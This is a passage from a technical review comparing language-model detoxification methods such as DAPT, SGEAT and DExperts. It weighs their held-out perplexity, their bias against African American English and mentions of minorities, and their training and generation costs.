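Extra data could still help DAPT in a weaker sense, if training on web text harms perplexity less than training on something else. Wang and colleagues tested this fairly directly by fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 144,000 comments that people had labelled non-toxic.

| Training text | Documents or comments | Average toxicity score of the text | Held-out perplexity | Toxicity probability |
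|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 10.18 | 59% |
| Web documents (DAPT) | 150,000 | 0.01 | 10.40 | 43% |
| Self-generated documents (SGEAT) | 50,000 | 0.03 | 11.19 | 37% |
| Non-toxic comments | 144,000 | 0.17 | 11.51 | 61% |

Perplexity rose by 13% after training on comments but only 2% after training on web documents. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument that DAPT benefits from text similar to the model's original training data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because comments are usually much shorter than web documents and the two training sets probably contained different amounts of text.

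The effect is too small to explain why DExperts does so much worse. The model trained on comments has a loss 0.10 nats per token higher than DAPT's, while DExperts' loss is 0.65 nats higher. Replacing DAPT's web documents with comments would therefore close only about a sixth of the gap.

Unsuitable data hurt detoxification more. The model trained on comments was slightly more toxic than the base model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the comments' higher toxicity and to the difference between comments and the original training text. Perspective API gave the supposedly non-toxic comments an average score of 0.17, about the same as the 0.16 for unfiltered OpenWebText. Training on them was therefore unlikely to make the model less toxic.

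SGEAT is a useful test of the premise because its training documents contain no new human writing. Its perplexity is higher than DAPT's, as one would expect if human-written web text helps, but still far below DExperts' 19.87. Domain-adaptive training can therefore keep perplexity fairly low without extra web text.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 530-billion-parameter model on the same number of documents with each method, SGEAT was substantially less toxic than DAPT at the same perplexity after one epoch. SGEAT's advantage therefore doesn't depend on having more documents.

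Mixing the sources gave intermediate results. With half the documents from each, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.67 and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.46, compared with 10.40 and 0.47 for DAPT alone and 11.19 and 0.43 for SGEAT alone. A developer can therefore choose between lower perplexity and lower toxicity by changing the mixture, without changing the training method.

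The quality of the generated training text also affects perplexity. When Wang and colleagues trained the 126-million-parameter model on documents from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its perplexity was 18.76, compared with 19.55 after training on its own documents. Both were above the base model's 17.76. But the larger model's text reduced toxicity less, with expected maximum toxicity at 0.41 instead of 0.39.

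### Held-out results with the same data

The table Yang and colleagues objected to already comes close to a matched-data comparison. In Wang and colleagues' version, DExperts had all of DAPT's data plus a roughly equal number of other documents from the same corpus. Its perplexity was still 19.87, compared with DAPT's 10.40, so a lack of suitable data can't explain the difference.

The expert and anti-expert were not poor language models either. On the nine language tasks, a model trained on toxic web text averaged 54.2%, almost the same as DAPT and the base model, while DExperts averaged 46.2%. The damage evidently arises when DExperts combines the models' predictions.

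The DExperts formula suggests why extra web text doesn't help DExperts as much as it helps DAPT. If training on web text leads both the expert and the anti-expert to give a word ten times the probability that the base model gives it, the two increases cancel. DExperts therefore discards much of what its two models learn about web text in general, even though that knowledge would help predict held-out text.

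This disadvantage is a consequence of the method, though one could call it unfair. Giving DExperts more web text would not remove it, because the formula would still cancel what the expert and anti-expert models had in common.

In Gehman and colleagues' comparison, DAPT also did better than vocabulary shifting, which learned from similar data. At its stronger setting, vocabulary shifting had slightly higher perplexity than DAPT. Its toxicity probability was 39% on non-toxic prompts and 80% on toxic prompts, compared with 23% and 59% for DAPT.

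But vocabulary shifting is a weak representative of inference-time methods, because it ignores context. More data would not remove that limit.

Xu and colleagues matched the data more broadly by training DAPT, a classifier for PPLM and a second model for GeDi on the same collection of online comments. They then measured perplexity on tweets, so none of the methods had the advantage of training on text from the test's source. All three raised perplexity on non-toxic tweets in standard English, and PPLM roughly doubled it. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the difference between comments and tweets.

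They also had crowdworkers compare each method's continuations with the base model's. The workers rated every method's text as less fluent than the base model's, except DAPT's. This is some evidence that fine-tuning preserves quality better even without its usual advantage in data. But GeDi's strength setting differed between the perplexity and fluency tests.

### Generated text with the same data

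Matching the training data gives a different ranking when researchers judge generated text. Liu and colleagues generated continuations directly from DExperts' non-toxic expert, a GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on non-toxic comments. This is in effect DAPT with DExperts' comments instead of web documents.

The expert alone had a toxicity probability of 0.46 and an output perplexity of 40.61. DExperts did better on both measures, with 0.13 and 32.41, but it also used the toxic comments. It can learn what to avoid from toxic examples, which ordinary fine-tuning cannot use directly.

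The expert also did worse than DAPT, which scored 0.36 and 31.21. Both are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Large, but they were trained on different text, and DAPT was trained for three epochs instead of one. The expert's output perplexity was 30% higher, probably because it was trained on comments and wrote text that resembled them, which was less predictable to GPT-2 XL.

DExperts avoids much of this problem because the expert and anti-expert share that style, so the formula largely cancels it. Liu and colleagues' version without the expert lacks this cancellation, so it discourages the style of comments as well as their toxicity. It reached a toxicity probability of 0.19, but its output perplexity was 52.02. Its text was also more repetitive than the base model's, scoring 0.73 for distinct three-word sequences, compared with 0.85.

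Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with sentiment, trying to make text more positive or more negative. For DExperts, they fine-tuned one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones, for a total of about 225,000 tokens. DAPT used 13 million tokens of positive web text or 58 million tokens of negative web text. The table gives the results for neutral prompts, with the large version of DExperts.

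| Method | Training text | Positive continuations when steering towards positive | Output perplexity | Positive continuations when steering towards negative | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 50.0% | 29.28 | 50.0% | 29.28 |
| DAPT | Web documents | 77.2% | 30.52 | 33.3% | 32.86 |
| Fine-tuned expert alone | Film reviews | 79.8% | 64.32 | 24.3% | 65.11 |
| DExperts | Film reviews | 94.5% | 45.83 | 3.8% | 45.91 |

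DExperts changes sentiment more than DAPT does, but its text has 40% to 50% higher perplexity. Compared with the model fine-tuned on film reviews, DExperts also changes sentiment more, and its text has about 29% lower perplexity. Whether DExperts appears to damage fluency therefore depends on the fine-tuned model's training text. The film-review comparison is still not exactly matched, because DExperts uses both sets of reviews and the fine-tuned model uses one.

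Liu and colleagues also retrained GeDi on the film reviews they had used for DExperts. This made GeDi's control over sentiment 1 to 2 percentage points worse, so they kept the original version, which had been trained on a different set of film reviews. Switching between the two sets had little effect, unlike the much larger change from web documents to film reviews in the fine-tuned models.

### Toxic web text as a contrast

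In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) drew all their training text from OpenWebText. They ranked the documents in a third of the corpus by Perspective API score, then trained separate copies of the smallest GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% and 5% and the most toxic 2% and 5%.

Park and Rudzicz used a toxic model during generation by adapting the self-debiasing formula. They replaced the predictions made after a toxic introduction with those of the model trained on toxic documents. They tested each combination on the 1,225 prompts that had led all five of Gehman and colleagues' original set-ups to produce highly toxic text.

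| Model used for generation | Toxic text without a contrast | With the model trained on the most toxic 5% | With the model trained on the most toxic 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.9% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| DAPT, least toxic 2% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| DAPT, least toxic 5% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.8% |

Fine-tuning made much better use of the corpus. Training on the least toxic 5%, about 720 megabytes of text, reduced toxic output to 11.2%. Contrasting the base model with one trained on the most toxic 5%, about 980 megabytes, reduced it only to 29.5%.

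Ordinary self-debiasing, which needs only a written description, reached 31.7%, so hundreds of megabytes of toxic web text gave little or no improvement over a prompt. This is more surprising because Schick and colleagues had found that the smallest GPT-2 could not reliably recognise toxic text from a description.

The self-debiasing formula may be the limiting factor, because it barely reduces the probability of a rare word such as a slur, even if the toxic model makes that word many times as probable. Park and Rudzicz's results show that fine-tuning works better than this way of using toxic text, but not that it works better than every inference-time method with the same corpus.

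They measured toxicity but not perplexity, so their experiment doesn't show which method better preserves the model's predictions. But the two approaches can be combined. Toxicity was lowest when they applied the contrast to a model that had already undergone DAPT.

### Why DExperts has held-out perplexities of 20 and 45,707

Two studies that tested DExperts on held-out text reported very different perplexity results. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the comments used to train the expert and anti-expert, but the studies also differed in other ways.

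| | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-2 Large, 774 million parameters |
| Expert's training text | Non-toxic web documents | Non-toxic comments |
| Anti-expert's training text | Toxic web documents | Toxic comments |
| Scored text | Held out from the base model's training corpus | WikiText-2 |
| Base model's perplexity | 10.18 | 22.79 |
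| DExperts' perplexity | 19.87 | 45,707.24 |
| Increase in loss per token | 0.67 nats | 7.60 nats |

The two studies may also have used different values of the strength setting, α, and different amounts of preceding text for each prediction. The different base models directly explain little of the gap, because DExperts doubled perplexity in one study and multiplied it by about 2,000 in the other.

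Yang and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Two models trained only on comments may easily assign different probabilities to the next word in an encyclopedia article, for reasons unrelated to toxicity. DExperts uses every such difference as if it reflected toxicity and, with α at 2, squares the ratio of the two probabilities.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can raise the loss. Suppose the logarithm of the expert-to-anti-expert ratio varies randomly between words, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If the base model spreads its probability over many words, DExperts raises the average loss by about:

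α²σ² / 2

With α at 2, an increase of 0.67 nats corresponds to a σ of about 0.58, so the two models' probabilities typically differ by a factor of about 1.8. An increase of 7.60 nats corresponds to a σ of about 1.95, where they typically differ by a factor of 7. Because the increase in nats grows with the square of σ, a moderate rise in σ can turn a doubling of perplexity into a 2,000-fold increase.

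Real disagreements are not random in this way, so the calculation doesn't prove that comments caused the high figure. A direct test would change only the text used to train the expert and anti-expert, keeping the base model, the strength and the scored text the same. If Yang and colleagues are right, training them on web text should sharply lower perplexity on WikiText-2.

Such a result would support their view that comparing against a DExperts trained on comments is unfair. That objection would not apply to the DExperts result in Wang and colleagues' table, because the expert and anti-expert there had already been trained on web text.

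### Giving every method the same starting model

Another way to equalise the data is to train the base model on the extra text first, then compare it with and without an inference-time method. Both versions then share any general benefit from the text. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test when they combined SGEAT with DExperts.

| Starting model | Perplexity without DExperts | Perplexity with DExperts | Toxicity probability without DExperts | Toxicity probability with DExperts |
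|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.18 | 19.87 | 59% | 18% |
| SGEAT model | 11.19 | 20.21 | 37% | 14% |

DExperts multiplied perplexity by 1.95 when applied to the base model and by 1.81 when applied to the SGEAT model. Training with SGEAT first therefore only slightly reduced the proportional increase in perplexity. It also left less toxicity for DExperts to remove, so DExperts lowered toxicity by less.

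This design measures what an inference-time method adds to a further-trained model. It does not show which method makes better use of a fixed amount of text, because DExperts still uses the training data for its expert and anti-expert in addition to SGEAT's data. Testing that would require giving both methods the same amount of text and letting each use it in the way that suits it, because fine-tuning learns from clean examples and DExperts learns from the contrast between clean and toxic ones.

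Recent comparisons don't always control for data. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* tests DExperts and GeDi on GPT-2 Large but does not retrain them for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 2. On those newer models, it compares TIDE only with Reward-Augmented Decoding and SASA, which were easier to transfer. It leaves out DAPT altogether because it excludes methods that retrain the base model.

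That choice suits a study of methods for developers who cannot or do not want to train a model. But the remaining methods were trained on different data, because the researchers used publicly available trained components where these existed instead of retraining everything on one collection. Their results can help a developer choose among existing tools, though they don't separate the effect of each tool's method from the effect of its training text.

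## What perplexity a well-detoxified model should have

Detoxification is meant to make toxic text less probable, so it should raise perplexity on a held-out test set that contains toxic text. Comparisons of detoxification methods usually treat any rise in held-out perplexity as damage, but whether a rise indicates damage depends on which passages caused it.

### An ideal detoxified model

Imagine a model that never writes toxic documents but otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. If p(x) is the base model's probability for document x, and Z is the share of its documents that are non-toxic, then:

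ideal probability of x = p(x) / Z if x is non-toxic, and 0 if x is toxic

Dividing by Z raises the probability of every non-toxic document by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

About 4% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic, so 0.96 is a plausible value for Z, the total probability the original model gives to non-toxic documents. Removing the toxic documents then makes each non-toxic document 1.042 times as probable and lowers its total loss by 0.041 nats. In a 500-token document, that is 0.00008 nats per token, which lowers perplexity by 0.008%. But a single toxic document in the test set makes perplexity on the whole set infinite, because the detoxified model gives that document zero probability.

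A softer version makes toxic documents 100 times less probable instead of impossible. Perplexity then rises by 0.9% on a toxic 500-token document, but by only 0.03% on a test set in which 4% of the documents are toxic. Even if toxic documents became a million times less probable, perplexity on the whole test set would rise by 0.1%. DAPT raised GPT-2's perplexity by 2.9%, far more than removing toxic documents requires.

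*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) contains the same formula. The paper looks for the model that meets a given requirement while staying as close as possible to the base model, as measured by KL divergence. If every text must have some property, the solution is to remove the texts without it and rescale the probabilities of the rest. For the property "non-toxic", this is the ideal model above.

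Their framework also separates the necessary change from the avoidable one. For any model that never writes toxic text:

KL(model ‖ base) = KL(model ‖ ideal) + KL(ideal ‖ base)

The last term equals −log Z, or 0.041 nats per document in the example. Every such model must differ from the base model by at least this much, and any further difference is a side effect. Higher perplexity is therefore undesirable on non-toxic text but can be a sign of successful detoxification on toxic text.

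The ideal model can also be written token by token. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this ratio:

chance that the finished document is non-toxic, given this token / the same chance before this token

The ratio is close to 1 for most tokens and 0 for a token that makes the document certain to be toxic. Over a whole non-toxic document, the ratios multiply to 1/Z. GeDi's reweighting has a similar form, but it estimates whether the text so far is toxic, not whether the finished document will be.

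Neither family of methods has an advantage in principle, because a developer could approximate the ideal model by training or by reweighting tokens during generation. Rejection sampling would reproduce that model exactly with a perfect classifier and unlimited attempts. Khalifa and colleagues chose training because their formula gives the relative probability of two finished texts but doesn't provide a direct way to generate one.

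### Results on non-toxic text

Gehman and colleagues measured perplexity on a non-toxic subset of their test set as well as on the whole set.

| Model | Change on the whole test set | Perplexity on the non-toxic subset | Change on the non-toxic subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | | 20.25 | |
| DAPT | +2.9% | 20.79 | +2.7% |
| DAPT on toxic text | +2.7% | 20.78 | +2.6% |
| Vocabulary shifting, weak | +0.5% | 20.34 | +0.4% |
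| Vocabulary shifting, strong | +5.3% | 21.38 | +5.6% |
| Attribute conditioning | +4.8% | 20.81 | +2.8% |

DAPT raised perplexity on non-toxic text almost as much as on the whole set, so nearly all the increase is a side effect. DAPT on toxic text shows the same pattern.

Only attribute conditioning in the table has a much smaller increase in perplexity on the non-toxic subset. We would expect this if the non-toxic marker in front of each document makes toxic text less probable. But its perplexity on non-toxic text still rose as much as DAPT's, and it reduced toxicity far less than DAPT did.

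Wang and colleagues suspected that toxic documents in their validation set partly caused the higher perplexity of detoxified models. To test this, they measured perplexity again on the least toxic 50%, 10% and 5% of the documents, ranked by Perspective API. The first row below gives the perplexity of their 1.3-billion-parameter base model, and the other rows give the change from it.

| Model | Whole validation set | Least toxic 50% | Least toxic 10% | Least toxic 5% |
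|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.18 | 9.65 | 9.31 | 9.07 |
| SGEAT (augmented) | +9.9% | +9.8% | +9.8% | +9.7% |
| DExperts | +95% | +91% | +90% | +92% |

SGEAT raises perplexity by 1.01 points on the whole test set and by 0.88 points on the least toxic 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxic documents caused some of the increase on the whole set. But the base model's perplexity is also lower on the cleaner text, so the same percentage increase comes to fewer points. SGEAT's percentage increase hardly changes, and DExperts still nearly doubles perplexity on the cleanest documents. Toxic text in the test set therefore explains very little of the increase in perplexity.

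Wang and colleagues report DAPT's perplexity for only one subset, the least toxic 10%, where it rose by 1.6%, compared with 2.2% on the whole set. DAPT comes closest to the ideal model here, but the test may favour it. The same classifier was used to select both DAPT's training documents and the test documents for low toxicity, so the two sets probably share topics and style.

Word banning has infinite perplexity even on the least toxic 10% of documents, presumably because some of them contain a banned word used in a harmless sense. Infinite perplexity on toxic text would be consistent with the ideal model, but on non-toxic text it is a clear failure.

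### Harmless text that classifiers score as toxic

The ideal model depends on how toxicity is defined. If it is defined by a classifier's scores, the model also loses every harmless text that the classifier mislabels as toxic. Wang and colleagues found that the document with the highest toxicity score in their pretraining corpus, 0.993, was an advertisement for a domestic cleaning service in Hertfordshire.

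Some of these errors are systematic. For example, Perspective API overrates the toxicity of African American English and of harmless mentions of minorities. Gehman and colleagues used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each text in their benchmark was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with toxicity scores at 0.16 for the prompts and 0.21 for their original continuations.

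Xu and colleagues trace such errors to two features of the labelled data. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so the names of these groups become associated with toxicity. DAPT therefore trains on text that lacks much of this language, while GeDi, PPLM and filters steer away from whatever their models associate with toxicity.

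Welbl and colleagues tested several methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. First, they removed documents from C4 based on their Perspective API scores and trained new models from scratch on the rest. This uses the same kind of data selection as domain-adaptive training, but it isn't domain-adaptive training because it doesn't start from an existing model. Second, they used rejection sampling with up to four attempts, using a separate classifier with a strict cut-off of 0.01. Third, they used PPLM.

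| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training on the least toxic 22% of C4 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Filtering continuations | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| All three combined | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity also made the models disproportionately worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

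The strict training filters help explain this. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, the usual cut-off, but the mildest filter removed 15% of the corpus and the strictest removed 78%. Nearly all the removed documents were therefore non-toxic by that standard. If harmless text about minorities tends to score slightly higher than other harmless text, a strict filter removes a larger share of it. DAPT is stricter still, training on only the least toxic 2% of its corpus.

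Errors in toxicity scoring also matter more as toxicity falls. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people more often disagreed with high toxicity scores. In Wang and colleagues' test of SGEAT combined with DExperts, about 34% of the continuations scored as toxic seemed harmless to most of the five human judges. A developer who tries to lower the score further will therefore suppress more and more harmless text.

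### Perplexity on African American English and mentions of minorities

Xu and colleagues measured the held-out perplexity of DAPT, PPLM and GeDi, all applied to a medium-sized GPT-2, on four sets of tweets:

- toxic tweets in standard English, which they call White-Aligned English
- non-toxic tweets in standard English
- versions of those non-toxic tweets in African American English
- 1,000 non-toxic tweets that contain words such as "gay" or "Muslim"

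All three methods raised perplexity substantially on toxic tweets, as they should, and less on non-toxic tweets in standard English. But the increase was disproportionately large on African American English and on tweets that mention minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic standard English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Loss therefore rose by 0.74 nats per token on the former and 1.46, about twice as much, on the latter.

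Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English tweets as on standard English ones, and under strong detoxification with GeDi it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets come in pairs with the same meaning, so differences in subject matter can't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues report that the gap widens with the strength of detoxification for every method they tested, including DAPT.

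The test may understate the harm. Xu and colleagues used Perspective API to select the non-toxic tweets, which would have excluded some harmless ones that it misjudged as toxic. Those are the tweets that a method trained on similarly biased labels is most likely to suppress.

Crowdworkers found a similar gap in generated text when Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. The detoxified text did worse on African American English prompts in topicality, fluency and style, with the largest drop in topicality. Workers preferred GeDi's text for topicality half as often on these prompts as on standard English ones.

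### Output perplexity after prompts in two dialects

The table gives the toxicity probability and the change in output perplexity from GPT-2 Large for Yang and colleagues' paired prompts in standard and African American English.

| Method | Output perplexity, standard English | Output perplexity, African American English | Toxicity probability, standard English | Toxicity probability, African American English |
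|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | | | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| DAPT | +43% | −15% | 40.8% | 48.9% |
| DExperts | +27% | +21% | 18.2% | 29.8% |

After standard English prompts, DAPT and DExperts both raise output perplexity, and DAPT raises it more. After African American English prompts, DAPT lowers it while DExperts raises it. Their ranking on perplexity therefore depends on the dialect of the prompts.

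The same change could explain both DAPT's lower perplexity and Xu and colleagues' finding that DAPT makes African American English harder to predict, though the two results seem to conflict. If DAPT makes the dialect less probable, the model will tend to continue in standard English, which the judge model predicts more easily. One of Xu and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. After a prompt in African American English about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, DAPT continued "in a dress because I'm in my 60s, but my husband had".

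One example can't establish the cause, and the two studies trained DAPT on different text. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring how often each method's continuations stay in the prompt's dialect. Until they do, the 15% fall is weak evidence that DAPT serves speakers of African American English better than DExperts does.

The toxicity figures have a similar problem. DExperts appears to leave much more toxicity after African American English prompts than after standard English ones, but Perspective API may be overestimating the toxicity of continuations in the dialect.

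### Wikipedia sentences about different groups

Wang and colleagues tested SGEAT on BOLD, a data set that includes Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds.

| Subject of the sentences | Base model's perplexity | SGEAT's perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | +9.5% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | +8.8% |
| European | 13.9 | 15.1 | +8.6% |
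| Asian | 13.5 | 14.8 | +9.6% |
| African | 14.1 | 15.4 | +9.2% |
| Hispanic | 15.6 | 17.2 | +10.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SGEAT doesn't worsen gender bias. They note that perplexity rises more for the Hispanic group and suspect that this comes from the base model, which already had the highest perplexity on those sentences. The percentage increases are similar across groups, and rounding to one decimal place could account for part of the differences.

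This is a better result than those of Xu and colleagues, but the test is easier. Encyclopedia sentences about a group are in formal standard English, so they don't show how well a model still predicts text written by members of the group. Wang and colleagues report no BOLD results for DAPT or DExperts, so the test can't be used to compare the two families.

### Neutral text in seven languages

The same question arises for speakers of different languages who use multilingual models. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and tested them in seven. Their data pairs each toxic sentence with a neutral one of the same meaning, so it is well suited to comparing perplexity on toxic and non-toxic text.

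The table gives averages over the seven test languages for Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model. Toxicity is the average Perspective API score, out of 100, of the model's responses to toxic sentences.

| Fine-tuning language | Toxicity score | Perplexity on toxic sentences | Perplexity on neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 35.8 | 35.0 |
| Spanish | 12.7 | 115.2 | 123.0 |
| German | 13.6 | 19.6 | 24.0 |
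| Arabic | 19.7 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| Russian | 21.7 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| English | 26.2 | 43.7 | 41.1 |
| Hindi | 31.2 | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| Chinese | 33.4 | 34.5 | 32.9 |

Training on Spanish or German reduced toxicity by similar amounts, but Spanish more than tripled perplexity on neutral sentences, while German lowered it by almost a third. Training on German also lowered perplexity on toxic sentences, even though the text the model generated became less toxic.

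The Hindi results come closest to the ideal pattern, with higher perplexity on toxic sentences and almost no change on neutral ones. But the model's output became more toxic. Higher perplexity on toxic text is therefore not enough to show that detoxification worked, and researchers still need to measure the toxicity of generated text.

The results also vary between models. mT5-Large's perplexity on neutral sentences rose from 70 to between 86 and 112, depending on which language Beniwal and colleagues used for training. BLOOM's fell with six of the seven languages. Each test set has only 100 sentences per language, and languages with high perplexity dominate the averages, so small differences mean little. The study doesn't include inference-time methods.

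### Test texts to report separately

A fair comparison should report held-out perplexity separately for each of these kinds of text, because a single average mixes intended changes with side effects.

| Test text | Desired result |
|---|---|
| Toxic text | Higher perplexity |
| Non-toxic text like the pretraining corpus | Almost no change |
| Non-toxic text that mentions minority groups | Almost no change |
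| Non-toxic text in a minority dialect, paired with standard English versions | Almost no change in either dialect |
| Non-toxic text in each language the model supports | Almost no change in any language |

Researchers should report changes in perplexity as percentages or in nats per token, because a change in points depends on how predictable the text was originally. People who know the dialect or language should decide which texts are non-toxic, at least for a sample, because a classifier would exclude some of the harmless texts most at risk.

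Among these studies, only the one by Xu and colleagues tests both families of methods on toxic text, ordinary non-toxic text, a minority dialect and text that mentions minorities. However, most of its perplexity results for GeDi come from a weaker setting than the one used for generation.

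## Training cost and generation cost

Perplexity does not measure how much compute a method needs for training or generation. The third premise in Yang and colleagues' argument is that domain-adaptive training requires further training, which inference-time methods avoid. This is true of word banning and self-debiasing, but not of DExperts, which needs two trained models. The premise also leaves out the compute needed to generate text, which is higher for most inference-time methods than for DAPT.

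### Training and data preparation

Liu and colleagues trained DExperts' expert and anti-expert on a single GPU and reported the training times for three sizes of GPT-2. They gave no time for DAPT, but its three epochs on 63 million tokens total 190 million, compared with 102 million for the expert and anti-expert together. At the large expert's training speed, DAPT would have taken about 30 hours.

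| Method | Training time | Seconds per 20-token continuation | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | about 30 hours (estimate) | 0.094 | 0.36 | 31.21 |
| DExperts, large (774M each) | 16.2 hours | 0.334 | 0.13 | 32.41 |
| DExperts, medium (355M each) | 7.9 hours | 0.240 | 0.13 | 32.51 |
| DExperts, small (124M each) | 3.1 hours | 0.186 | 0.12 | 38.20 |

Even the large version of DExperts took only about half as much training as DAPT. It took twice as long to train as the medium version, but toxicity and output perplexity barely changed, so more training would probably not have made DExperts' text much more fluent. This may not hold for held-out perplexity, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

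DExperts also works with far less training. Training it on 40,960 tokens of comments took about three minutes on one GPU, and that version reached roughly GeDi's toxicity level.

Some inference-time methods appear to need no training because their developers reuse a component that someone else trained, as UDDIA does with PPLM's classifier. Liu and colleagues also downloaded GeDi's second model pretrained. But they had to retrain PPLM's classifier because the original worked with GPT-2 Medium and they were using GPT-2 Large.

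Preparing the data can take longer than training. Gehman and colleagues scored about 7.5 million documents with Perspective API to find the 150,000 used for DAPT. Surana and colleagues report that the free version of the service accepts one request per second. Scoring 7.5 million documents at that rate would take 87 days. SGEAT needs scores for only 100,000 documents, which would take about 28 hours. Its augmented version needs twice as many, because it scores one set of documents to find prompts and another to find training text.

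SGEAT also has to generate its training documents. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it uses a third as many documents as DAPT, but its documents can be up to 1,000 tokens long, while DAPT's average about 420. SGEAT's 50,000 documents could therefore contain up to 50 million tokens, not far below DAPT's 63 million. With generation included, SGEAT may take as much compute as DAPT.

### Time per token and memory

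Yang and colleagues measured speed and memory on one consumer GPU, generating one text at a time with GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues timed some of the same methods on a different GPU. The last column below gives their times relative to the base model.

| Method | Seconds per token | Relative to base model | Memory (GiB) | Relative time in Liu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, DAPT | 0.03 | 1 | 4.46 | 1 |
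| GeDi | 0.03 | 1 | 5.32 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large | 0.10 | 3.3 | 11.53 | 3.6 |
| UDDIA | 0.59–0.70 | 20–23 | 5.36 | not tested |
| PPLM | 1.40 | 47 | 5.59 | 270 |

DAPT adds nothing to the base model's generation time or memory, because it changes only the values of the weights. DExperts runs three models for every token and keeps all three in memory. UDDIA and PPLM need little extra memory but are much slower, because they compute gradients while generating. For a 20-token continuation, UDDIA takes 12 to 14 seconds and DAPT takes 0.6 seconds.

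The two studies report similar slowdowns relative to the base model for DExperts, but not for PPLM or GeDi. PPLM took about as long in both, at 1.40 and 1.27 seconds per token, but the base model took 0.03 seconds per token in one and 0.005 in the other. Liu and colleagues may have got the lower base-model time by generating several continuations at once, which uses a GPU more efficiently. The difference for GeDi is harder to explain, because GeDi runs a second network at every step and so should take noticeably longer than the base model, as Liu and colleagues found.

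Yang and colleagues attribute UDDIA's advantage over PPLM to the small number of weights it adjusts. But they ran PPLM with Liu and colleagues' settings, under which it updates the network's internal state 10 times per token, whereas UDDIA makes one update per token in each attempt. The number of updates could explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues list slow generation among UDDIA's limitations, but they mention only training cost when they argue about fairness.

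Elapsed time can also understate extra computation. In Yang and colleagues' debiasing tests on the smallest GPT-2, self-debiasing took 1.35 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.34 for the base model. Self-debiasing processes the ordinary text and the text with the added introduction in parallel, which adds little time when a GPU is handling a single request and has spare capacity. On a busy server, the second text would take capacity from other users. Wang and colleagues count the extra work instead, and describe self-debiasing as several times slower than normal generation.

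They also label rejection sampling as four times slower, which is its worst case, when it uses all four allowed attempts. The average number of attempts is 1.04 if 4% of continuations are toxic, 1.9 if half are, and 3.4 if 90% are. This average equals the factor by which rejection sampling raises the probability of a non-toxic continuation. Each attempt also needs a toxicity score. At one request per second, waiting for Perspective API would take longer than generating 20 tokens with GPT-2 Large.

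Slow generation also limits how thoroughly a method can be tested. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation in Liu and colleagues' tests, so their full set of 250,000 continuations would have taken 73 days on one GPU. They instead tested PPLM on a tenth of the prompts and chose its settings using only 20 prompts. Repeating that search for the sentiment experiments would have taken too long, so PPLM may have done worse there than it could have.

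### A tenfold slowdown in a replication of DExperts

Surana and colleagues found a much larger slowdown when they replicated DExperts in 2026 with three copies of the smallest GPT-2. The average time for a 20-token continuation rose from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. None of the continuations scored as toxic, compared with 4.2% for the base model.

Surana and colleagues attribute the tenfold increase in generation time to running three models, combining their predictions and accessing more memory. Three equally large models should take about three times as long as one, and Liu and colleagues measured 3.6 times. The rest may come from the software. For example, a program that reprocesses the whole text for every new token, instead of reusing stored keys and values, would be much slower. Surana and colleagues don't say whether theirs did this, so the tenfold figure applies to their implementation and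 not to DExperts in general.

Surana and colleagues also tested DExperts on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text that expresses prejudice without slurs. The average time rose to 3.2 seconds, and 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. They call this a "double penalty" and suggest that DExperts spends longer searching for a safe continuation when a prompt is difficult.

However, DExperts does the same calculation for every token, whatever the text is about, and doesn't search. The ToxiGen continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which alone would raise the time from 2.0 to about 3.0 seconds. Longer prompts could account for the remaining 0.2 seconds.

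### When generation costs more than training

DAPT needs extra computation once, for training, while DExperts runs extra models for every token it generates, so which method uses less computation overall depends on how much text the system will generate. By a common rule of thumb, a model with P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations to generate a token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6P operations, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction.

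DAPT's training then costs:

63 million tokens × 3 epochs × 6P = 1,134 million × P

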